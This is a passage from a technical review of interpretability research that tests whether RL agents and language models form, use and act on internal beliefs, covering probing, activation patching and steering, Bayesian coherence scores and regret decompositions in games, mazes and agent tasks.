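A probe meant to read an agent's belief may instead read its decision. *ALER* (2026) probed an agent in a version of the T-shaped maze where it had to apply rules to the initial cue, such as inverting it, before choosing a turn. In the hardest version, a probe identified the correct turn from one of the network's internal states 70% of the time. When the researchers trained and tested probes only on successful episodes, accuracy rose to 87%. In those episodes, the correct turn is also the one the agent takes, so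 the probe could be reading the agent's choice rather than its knowledge of the right turn. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that the agent succeeds when it knows the right turn. Failed episodes would separate knowledge from choice, because in them the correct turn and the chosen one differ.

To test whether an agent uses a belief, researchers change the activations and observe what the agent does. The crudest method is to disrupt them. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent to navigate mazes while seeing only a three-by-three patch. Disturbing the parts of its memory most closely correlated with its routes doubled the length of its paths and halved its success rate. This shows that the agent needs those activations, but not that they hold a belief, because damage to almost any important part of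 a network makes play worse. If they hold a belief about where the goal is, changing that belief should send the agent to a particular wrong place.

*Patching* and *steering* allow a more specific test of whether an agent uses its belief. Patching copies activations from one situation into another, while steering adds a chosen direction to them, often one that a probe has learned to associate with a fact. Suppose the agent holds the Queen and faces a bet. If it uses its belief, raising the probability that the opponent holds the Jack from 0.2 to 0.3 should turn a fold into a call. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 should not change the move, since calling is already better.

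Any large enough change to a network's activations can change a move, so researchers compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. They also need to check that the agent still plays sensibly. Even directions that a probe relies on can have little effect on a network's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed only 6% of a language model's answers.

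An agent may be using information even when an intervention on it has no effect, because the network may hold copies elsewhere. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), patching a changed position for the agent or its goal into a single layer never altered the model's move in 456 runs, but patching all the layers together always did.

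### Making a Sokoban agent follow a worse plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind on a reinforcement learning agent. It examines planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. It has three layers of recurrent units arranged in the same grid as the board, and it updates them three times before each move.

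The researchers probed for two concepts at every square:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Each probe read only the 32 activations at the corresponding position in one layer. On unseen levels, these probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given the raw board. Adding neighbouring positions to the input greatly improved the raw-board probes but hardly improved the activation probes. The network had therefore already combined information from the surrounding squares and stored its plan for each square at that square's own position.

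Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of intended routes. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the network's internal updates. The network extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels it began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of what the agent later did.

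They then tested whether the agent followed these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. To steer it, they added the probe's direction for a concept to the activations at a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k ,$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the activation vector at that square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for class *k*. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent still solved the level and did so by the long route.

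| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked, and their success rates varied widely between sets, so the averages make the comparison look more precise than it is. But the probe directions did better in every layer. The agent also had to complete the puzzle, so the changes can't have succeeded just by breaking it. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

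A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so there is no uncertain state for it to form a belief about, and the experiment is evidence about the use of a plan. Decoding the plan might also be a way to measure *v*, the move an agent ranks highest. A move that departs from the decoded plan could be an action choice failure.

However, the probes are trained on what the agent eventually does, so they can detect only occasional failures to carry out a plan. If an agent always planned to go left but went right because of a fault in its output, a probe would learn to label that plan "right" and the results would not show the fault.

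### Changing a belief inside an agent

As of late 2026, hardly any published work does for an uncertain belief what Bush and colleagues did for a plan. Many studies stop at decoding. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), for example, used linear decoders to recover the positions of foraging agents as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but the future position of an agent with regular habits is predictable whether or not it plans. Allchin's method goes further by editing activations along the direction of the decoded state and checking whether the agent's move changes as the task's rules imply. But the agent in those tests sees every symbol, so the edit changes its record of a known fact rather than an uncertain belief.

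Other experiments change what an agent knows without first decoding a belief. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) replaced a robot policy's stored history with one from the opposite task. The robot then acted on the replacement history, even though that history pointed to the wrong target. Saving and reloading the robot's own history reproduced its original movements exactly, so the swapping procedure did not cause the change. This is good evidence that the policy uses its memory, but it does not show what the policy infers from it. The household agents of Wang and colleagues, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, received corrections as text in the prompt, so correcting them did not require knowing how the network stores a belief.

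The clearest case of decoding and altering actual probabilities comes from a network that does not play games. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two simple automata, each with a hidden state, so that the output of one was the input of the other. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the resulting sequence. An ideal observer would use Bayes' rule to maintain a belief about each automaton's hidden state. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the transformer's final layer, explaining at least 99.2% of their variation.

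The two beliefs occupied separate parts of the activations, so the researchers could replace one and leave the other alone. They took the belief about one automaton from a different sequence, patched it in, and compared the transformer's next prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. Patching closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the Bayesian answer. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, as they should if the network computes its prediction from the belief. The method did not work for every pair of automata the researchers tried.

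This also addresses the problem with Player A's probe, because the researchers checked the decoded belief against both the network's own output and the correct posterior. But a predictor has no payoffs and no moves to rank, so it can't fail to choose a best response. In Kuhn poker, the equivalent experiment would be to train a network to play for chips, find the direction that encodes the probability that the opponent has the Jack, and gradually raise that encoded probability from 0 to 1 while the network holds the Queen and faces a bet. A network that uses the belief correctly should switch from folding to calling at 1/4.

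## Reading beliefs from language models, and steering them

With an open-weight language model, researchers can record a move, ask for a belief about the hidden state and read the activations, all at the same decision. Sobotka and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The prompts told the models to reply with a move and nothing else. The models played three games:

- Matrix games, in which each player chooses A or B at the same time. The payoffs varied at random from game to game, and the opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
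- A larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- The Chameleon, a party game in which three of the four players know which of 16 listed words is the secret one. Each player says one related word, then everyone votes on who doesn't know the secret. That player, the chameleon, wins by escaping the vote or by guessing the word.

The researchers decoded beliefs by training linear probes to predict the true hidden facts from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model moved. They obtained stated beliefs by giving the model the same history and asking it a question.

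### Decoded and stated beliefs

They compared decoded and stated beliefs on five facts: how often the matrix opponent plays each option, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card in poker, the identity of the chameleon, and the secret word. The decoded beliefs were more accurate for the first four. The stated beliefs were sometimes barely better than always guessing the most common answer, and for the equilibrium they were worse than that.

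The exception was the secret word, which the models named more accurately than the researchers could decode it. Training an ordinary probe was impractical for the words, so the researchers measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own internal vector for each candidate word. They did not fit this readout to correct answers.

That difference suggests that some of the advantage of decoded beliefs in the other four results may come from training the probe. In the matrix games, each probe learned from about 2,600 games labeled with the correct answers, while the stated beliefs involved no such training. A fairer comparison would use the same games to fit a correction to the stated beliefs.

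To check whether the probes on Llama were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves. It estimated how often the opponent plays A almost as well as the probe did, because counting past moves gives a good estimate. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or at telling which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did well above chance on both. Neither answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt, so at least in Llama, the model's layers must have done some of the inference. Probes also recovered almost nothing about the opponent's type from the early layers and the most from the later-middle ones, as expected if the network works out the type before choosing its move.

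### Longer chains of inference

The researchers then made the opponent's type harder to infer. In the one-step version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, for example 0.28 for the first type and 0.63 for the second. The model only had to match these to the opponent's past moves. In the two-step version, each type had one probability for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium before comparing that with the opponent's past moves.

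Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step version, but less than 65% of the time in the two-step version. With three steps, accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a nonlinear probe fell in the same way, so the information was probably missing and not just stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

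Some of the decline in the three-step version may be unavoidable because the evidence is weak. In the researchers' sample prompt, the payoffs imply that one type plays A about 51% of the time and the other 70%. After 15 rounds, even a perfect reasoner would pick the right type only about 78% of the time. But weak evidence does not explain the drop from one step to two. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, identified the type more often in the two-step version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the second pair of probabilities gave these models another chance to tell the types apart. The open-weight models, which had to answer at once, did worse with the same extra evidence, so their drop is a failure of belief formation.

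### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

A player has to keep revising its belief as a game goes on. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues introduced a way to score these revisions, the *Bayesian coherence coefficient*. Take two possible hidden states, *z* and *z*′, and let $b_t$ be the belief after observation $o_t$. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between them:

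$$\hat\Delta_t=\ln\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')}-\ln\frac{b_{t-1}(z)}{b_{t-1}(z')} .$$

Bayes' rule says that this change should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_t=\ln P(o_t\mid z,h)-\ln P(o_t\mid z',h),$$

where *h* is the history before the observation. The coefficient is the correlation between the two over many games:

$$\mathrm{BCC}_t=\operatorname{corr}(\hat\Delta_t,\Lambda_t).$$

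For the two types above, a move of A should change the log-odds of the first type by ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81, and a move of B should change them by ln(0.72/0.37) = +0.67. A correlation is unchanged when all the updates are too large or too small by the same factor, so the researchers also report the slope of the observed updates against the correct ones, which should be 1.

Imran and colleagues applied the coefficient to the probabilities that language models assign to pieces of text, such as an author's name after a remark about the speaker's tastes. Larger models were more coherent, with the coefficient rising from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. But every model updated too little, with a slope below 1. In Ilanyan and Jain's study, Llama's updates to its poker beliefs were several times too large, so the direction of the error seems to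 depend on the task or on how the researcher measures the belief.

Sobotka and colleagues extended the coefficient to decoded and stated beliefs and tracked it through each game. In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs were much more coherent than the stated ones. Coherence then declined for both. For decoded beliefs, it fell below half of its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games began near 1 and then dropped, so its updates were about the right size at first but later too small.

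The shrinking updates would be explained if the network stores the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A. Each new move changes that share by less than the one before, whereas Bayes' rule requires the tenth move to shift the log-odds as much as the first. Uneven memory could also contribute. In round 15, a probe quickly learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations, but took much longer to learn to recover the moves in the middle.

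In poker and The Chameleon, no rule specifies how likely an opponent is to make a particular bet or say a particular word. The researchers took these likelihoods from the opposing model, by asking how probable its move would have been with each possible card or role. This is a sensible standard because the opponent was that model, but a player could fall short of it either by mishandling the evidence or by not knowing how its opponent behaves.

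### What the models could have earned

In about 95% of the matrix games, a best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure exaggerates how often the models went wrong, because the comparison uses the probabilities a model gives to its two moves. A model that gives the better move a probability of 99% still earns slightly less than a player who always chooses it. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion using each model's single most likely move, but the best response must have earned more in a much smaller share of games in that comparison, since the models did better than random players.

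On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's actual strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. The best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5, recovering 96.2% of the loss. If the decoded belief is Llama's belief, the formation term accounts for only 3.8% of the loss, and the use and choice terms together account for the rest. Some of that 3.8% is unavoidable, because no player can learn the opponent's exact strategy from a limited number of rounds.

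A preference for the letter A explains part of the poor play. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, Llama gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. The preference stayed with the letter A when the researchers listed B first. This could be a failure of action choice, if Llama ranks the options correctly and the letter then distorts its output, or a failure of belief use, if the letter affects the ranking itself. The experiment did not measure the ranking separately, so it can't distinguish the two.

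Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt and asked the models for their move again. The moves changed a lot and the preference for A weakened, but payoffs did not improve consistently in any of the three games. In a matrix game, a player with an accurate belief and a list of payoffs only needs to compare the average payoffs of two moves. The models evidently reacted to the stated belief but often failed to make that comparison correctly. This is good evidence of a failure of belief use because it doesn't depend on whether the models had already formed the belief.

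Three newer models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better. The researchers could not read these models' activations, so they repeated only the tests that use stated beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best response to its own stated belief earned more than its actual play in only 8.5% of two-option games, but in 28.1% of three-option games. More options give any player more chances to go wrong, but a random player's rate of wrong moves would rise only from a half to two thirds. GPT-5.4 mini also favoured one letter, B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did not favour a letter, and their updates stayed coherent for longer. Both wrote out their reasoning first, and Claude's often included an explicit estimate of the opponent's strategy. The three models came out between August 2025 and March 2026, so the results for the open-weight models are a poor guide to the best systems of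 late 2026.

### Splitting regret in a maze

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, one of the same models, but let it reason in writing before each move. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The prompt showed the whole maze each time, so nothing was hidden. Belief here means the model's representation of where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

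The researchers decoded this belief with probes, once at the end of the prompt and once at the end of the reasoning. They estimated the model's preferences by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the values that would explain an agent's moves. Their version gives each state a value and assumes that the model chooses each move with a probability proportional to the exponential of the resulting state's value.

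Let *b*(*s*) be the decoded probability of state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the inferred value of making move *a* there. If the agent knew the state, its regret would be the highest value available there minus the value of its move. Averaging over the decoded belief gives the expected regret:

$$\Delta=\sum_s b(s)\left[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Now add and subtract the value of the best single move for an agent that has to choose without knowing the state, $\max_{a'}\sum_s b(s)Q(s,a')$. The regret then splits into two parts:

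$$\Delta=\underbrace{\max_{a'}\sum_s b(s)Q(s,a')-\sum_s b(s)Q(s,a)}_{R}+\underbrace{\sum_s b(s)\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-\max_{a'}\sum_s b(s)Q(s,a')}_{I}.$$

*R*, the *belief-action gap*, is what the agent loses by not choosing the best move for its decoded belief. *I*, the *value of perfect state information*, is what it could gain on average by learning the true state before moving. Neither can be negative. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. The best single move is up, which has an expected value of 3.95, and an agent that knew its position would average 5.34. So *R* is 1.48, *I* is 1.39 and their sum is 2.87.

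Okcu and colleagues take the expectations in this split under the decoded belief, whereas the three-term identity takes every expectation under the correct posterior *m*. No term in their split therefore measures whether the decoded belief is correct. The table shows the difference for players A, B and D from the earlier example, in which a player holds the Queen and faces a bet, and the opponent has the Jack with probability 1/3. It uses the actual chip payoffs.

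| Player | Belief in the Jack | Move | *R* | *I* | Regret under the correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/3 | fold | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A | 0.1 | fold | 0 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.1 | call | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

A and B lose the same amount, but A's gap is zero because folding is right given its mistaken belief. A's misplaced confidence also lowers its value of information, so its total is only 0.3, compared with 1 for B. D's move has no regret but the largest gap of the three. *R* therefore measures consistency between belief and move, combining use and choice. *I* does not measure belief formation, because it can be large for a player like B, whose belief is perfect.

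### Before and after reasoning

For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose a move straight from the prompt, before any reasoning. These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information, *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

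After reasoning, the gap was more than 40% smaller, although the decoded belief was less certain. On positions held out from their training, the probes identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the move more consistent with the belief without making the belief more certain.

The model probably still had access to its position after reasoning. The probe used at that stage reads the last three tokens of the written text, and by then those activations may encode the chosen move more than the model's position. The maze is still in the prompt, where the model can use it. The model answered 82.8% of direct questions about nearby walls, the key and the door correctly before it chose a move, and 83.0% afterwards.

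The estimate of the gap is also uncertain. On held-out positions, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A large gap could mean that the model acts against its preferences or that the researchers estimated those preferences badly. The values inferred before reasoning predicted moves barely better than guessing, so some of the fall in *R* may come from a better estimate of the model's preferences rather than better decisions. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both columns.

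### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move at many points in its reasoning to find when its preferred move stopped changing. In the median decision, this happened 49% of the way through. The average probability of the final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, they could identify the sentence in which the model stated its move. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, typically by more than 500 tokens.

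When the model's preferred move changed, the accuracy of its answers about the maze seldom changed. At each point the researchers asked it six questions: whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, and an answer became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. This suggests that the decision often got worse for reasons other than a mistaken belief about the model's immediate surroundings. However, the questions didn't cover the model's position or the goal's location, so it could still have chosen a worse move because it was wrong about one of these.

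The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. In 396 tests, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Depending on how much reasoning they transplanted, the model gave the move from the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Even the first tenth of the reasoning was enough. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases. But the transplanted text also describes the maze at a different decision, so it could have changed the model's belief, its choice of move or both.

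Changing the activations had much less effect than changing the text. The researchers edited the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens, from which they could predict well how settled the model was on a move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all of these tokens' activations at one layer with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The comparison with text is uneven, because new text changes the activations at every layer, while these edits changed one layer at a time. Editing one layer can be too little to alter a move, as in the earlier study of goal-directedness.

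### Two explanations for weak steering

Sobotka and colleagues steered their models by adding the probe's own weights to the activations. In the matrix games, they pushed the model towards believing that the opponent had a different strategy, then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent really has that strategy. Counting any movement in the right direction, it did so in about 70% of trials, where 50% would be chance. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss was about 50%. It was also about 50% for the models in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to steer with the same untrained readout that had decoded the secret word poorly.

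Steering may have a weak effect because the model represents the belief along the steered direction but makes little use of it when choosing a move. Alternatively, the probe may have found a direction from which the belief can be read but which the rest of the network does not use. The three-step matrix games point to a mismatch between what probes read and what the model uses, since Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the version where probes did worst.

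Sobotka and colleagues reply that the two explanations largely coincide under their definition of a belief, which is the best estimate a linear probe can read at the point of decision. Every later component of the network begins by applying a linear map to the same activations, so it can easily access whatever a linear probe can find. If the move depends on another representation that does not incorporate this estimate, the model is still failing to turn available information into good play. They add that their payoff comparison involves no steering and that stated beliefs lead to the same conclusion.

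The reply defends the claim that the models waste information, but it is less convincing as evidence that they misuse a belief they hold. A probe trained on the true answers can extract a correct estimate from a network that has misread its evidence. Player A's fold in the earlier case, which followed such a misreading, would then look like a failure of belief use. The point about payoffs does not remove this problem, because the comparison relies on the same probe. The evidence from stated beliefs does not depend on the probe, but a model may state one belief and act on another.

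The direction that best reads a concept from a model's activations can be less effective than another direction for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three language models while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. The directions ranged from the one that separates two groups of activations as cleanly as possible to the plain difference between the two group averages. For truthfulness, the direction that read the concept best changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in averages did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already reported that directions based on averages classify statements about as accurately as ordinary probes but have more influence on a model's output.

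To see why, suppose one activation contains the belief plus some noise, and a second contains only the noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering with its weights raises the first activation but also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with the belief. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a language model judging factual statements. Only about 12% of the features that a truth probe weighted most were among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, several times as many as removing features that mattered mainly to the probe.

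The clearest demonstration is in *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), which used a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states, so that the correct belief, and the correct prediction for any belief, could be calculated. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the belief almost perfectly, but editing the activations along its directions barely changed the network's predictions. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, decoded the belief less accurately, but edits along its directions brought the predictions close to the correct ones. The error after an edit was 0.214 with the least-squares probe and 0.002 with the ridge probe.

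The explanation lies in how the two probes weight each independent direction of variation in the activations:

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight from a slight correlation with the belief, even if the network never uses it. Adding the penalty to the denominator prevents this. A researcher who had tried only the first probe might have concluded that the network held an accurate belief and ignored it, which would have been wrong.

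Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well the edits work. Sobotka and colleagues chose theirs by how well the probe decoded, so their weak steering results could partly reflect the probes. Steering along a difference in averages doesn't always work either. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B bets differently after a final gain or loss than after one that exists only on paper. They could read from its activations which kind a prompt described, but steering along the difference in averages left the median wager unchanged and raised the average wager slightly, whichever direction they steered.

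Walsh and Barkett also steered the model while asking it directly whether the gain or loss was final, which helps to tell the two explanations apart. Steering towards "final" raised the share of "final" answers only from 14% to 20%, so the direction had little control even over the model's answer about the fact. Their null result for wagers is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the fact when betting. In a matrix game, the equivalent check would be to steer the model and ask it how often its opponent plays A. If the answer changed as intended but the move did not, the model would probably not be using its belief. If neither changed, the steering would more likely be at fault.

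## When a correct belief and a wrong move show a failure of use

Suppose a player with the Queen faces a bet from the opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks. The player states the correct probability of 1/3 for the Jack, then folds. It seems to have held the right belief and failed to use it, but that conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The belief that the researcher measured is the one that governed the move.
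2. It contains everything that the right move depends on.
3. The player wants the payoff that the researcher assumes, which here is chips.
4. The researcher has valued the moves correctly, taking account of the opponent and any later play.
5. The player forms a belief, ranks its moves and chooses one in stages that can fail separately.

### Whether the measured belief governed the move

A language model can produce a probability when asked for one and choose its move without using it. If the belief and the move come from separate prompts, they may even be based on different assumptions about the opponent.

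Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that needs no assumption about the agent's payoffs. If a stated belief *b* contains all the information about the hidden state *s* that influenced the move *a*, then the move cannot reveal anything more about *s*:

$$P(s\mid b,a)=P(s\mid b).$$

Suppose the opponent tends to hesitate before bluffing. After every bet, a player might state a 1/3 chance that the opponent holds the Jack, but call only if the opponent hesitated. The opponent would then hold the Jack in more than a third of the hands the player called, so the player must have known something that its stated belief left out. Its folds might all be correct, yet a researcher who relied on the stated 1/3 would count them as failures of use.

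The belief also has to guide the move, so as the stated probability of a state rises, the agent should shift towards moves with higher payoffs in that state. Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about payoffs, behavior can show only whether these two conditions hold. If both do, some roughly rational agent with the stated belief would have behaved the same way.

They applied the test to four medical diagnosis tasks, in which a model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action carried information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability lacked, though usually not much. Knowing the action as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others.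 The requirement that actions shift with beliefs clearly failed in only one combination.

The test can show that a stated belief is incomplete, but it cannot confirm that the belief governed the move. A player who folds every Queen passes the test whatever belief it states, because a move that never changes carries no information. Yet a researcher would suspect such a player of ignoring its belief.

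The best way to answer this objection is to supply the belief instead of measuring it. When Riemer and colleagues put the partner's next move in Rock, Paper, Scissors into Llama 3's prompt, more than half of the model's regret remained. An unstated belief about the partner could explain that result only if it contradicted the prompt.

### Whether the belief contains everything that matters

A player can be right about every fact a researcher asks about and still lack one it needs. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman examined this problem in 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, coding and other agent tasks. They asked each system for its next action and, separately, for facts about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. They tested GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, and seventeen fast systems, which pick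 from a list of options without writing reasoning. The six most accurate were GPT-6.1 and five of the fast systems.

| System | Situations with every fact right | Wrong action when every fact was right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong | Share of errors made with every fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94% | 11% | 30% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| Eikos-27B | 85% | 19% | 31% | 78% |
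| Qwen3.8-27B | 85% | 19% | 30% | 78% |
| Clef-27B | 83% | 20% | 32% | 76% |
| JEV | 83% | 21% | 38% | 73% |

Between 73% and 85% of these systems' errors followed correct reading. The share tended to rise with accuracy, partly because a system that reads more situations correctly has more opportunities to err after a correct reading. GPT-6.1 answered every question correctly in 94% of situations, so if its errors were unrelated to its reading, 94% of them would have followed correct answers. The actual figure was 85%, and GPT-6.1 chose wrongly almost three times as often when it had a fact wrong as when it had every fact right.

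More importantly, the questions may not have covered everything the action depended on. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't involve the system at all. Take a group *S* of all the situations that share the same goal, rules and correct answers, and let *G*(*s*) be the set of right moves in situation *s*. The questions are sufficient if at least one move is right in every situation in the group:

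$$\bigcap_{s\in S}G(s)\neq\emptyset .$$

In Kuhn poker, asking only which card the player holds and whether the opponent bet would fail this test. The correct answers can be "queen" and "yes" against both an opponent who often bluffs and one who never does, but the player should call the first and fold to the second. The researcher also has to check all the situations with the same correct answers together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If the right moves are A or B in one situation, B or C in another, and A or C in a third, every pair has a right move in common, but no move is right in all three.

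The questions about the original tasks were not always sufficient, so the 73% to 85% range is not a rate of belief use failures. Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the questions were sufficient. Each situation had four rules in order of priority and a default action, and the system had to apply the first rule whose condition held. A record of events established the four facts that the rules depended on, along with four irrelevant ones.

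JEV, a fast commercial system, answered almost all the questions about the relevant facts correctly. It always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts, but did so 79% of the time when given the record. In about half of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied. In most of the rest, it acted on a true but irrelevant fact. Adding JEV's own answers to the record raised its accuracy to 97%. When ordinary code applied the rules to the answers from JEV, Clef and two Qwen models, accuracy was between 96% and 100%.

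This is strong evidence that JEV could obtain the facts and apply the rules but often failed to do both together. It reported the facts in separate requests, so it may not have obtained all of them when it chose. Moving the relevant evidence to the end of the record raised its accuracy by about 8 points, so part of the difficulty was gathering the evidence.

GPT-6.1 made only 86 errors in the generated situations, and it had answered all four relevant questions correctly in 26 of them. Most of its errors there were therefore failures of belief formation, whereas 85% of its errors in the original tasks had followed correct answers. The tasks differ, but the contrast shows that the 85% figure is weak evidence about what caused those errors.

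In the household tasks of ALFWorld, JEV often failed to work out the next sub-goal, such as washing a mug before putting it away. Li and colleagues gave it different kinds of help in 644 situations. Listing all the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5 points, while stating the next sub-goal raised it by 16 points. Because the sub-goal follows from the facts and the final goal, failing to work it out is a failure of belief use rather than missing knowledge about the house. Extra facts can also lower accuracy. When Gemma had seen one needed object but not another, a list of unvisited places led it to go searching when it should have fetched the object it had seen, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 34%.

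Changing a single fact gives cleaner evidence because everything else stays the same, including whatever the researcher didn't ask about. Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the strong fast systems answered every question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

### Whether the agent wants the assumed payoff

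Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot reveal what an agent wants. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents its goals, and a planner *p*, which turns those goals into a policy π. The planner covers everything else about the agent, including its false beliefs, reasoning errors and slips. A planner and a reward function explain the agent's behavior if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, such a planner exists, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

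For a player who always folds the Queen to the opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks, all of these explanations fit:

| What the player wants | How it arrives at the fold |
|---|---|
| To win chips | It believes the Jack has probability 0.1 and reasons correctly |
| To win chips | It has the correct belief but folds from habit |
| Above all, not to lose two chips | It has the correct belief and reasons correctly |
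| To lose chips | It has the correct belief and reasons correctly, since folding loses more on average |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule |

Watching more hands does not remove the ambiguity. In every possible game, a player who wants to win chips and always picks the best move behaves exactly like a player who wants to lose chips and always picks the worst move for losing them.

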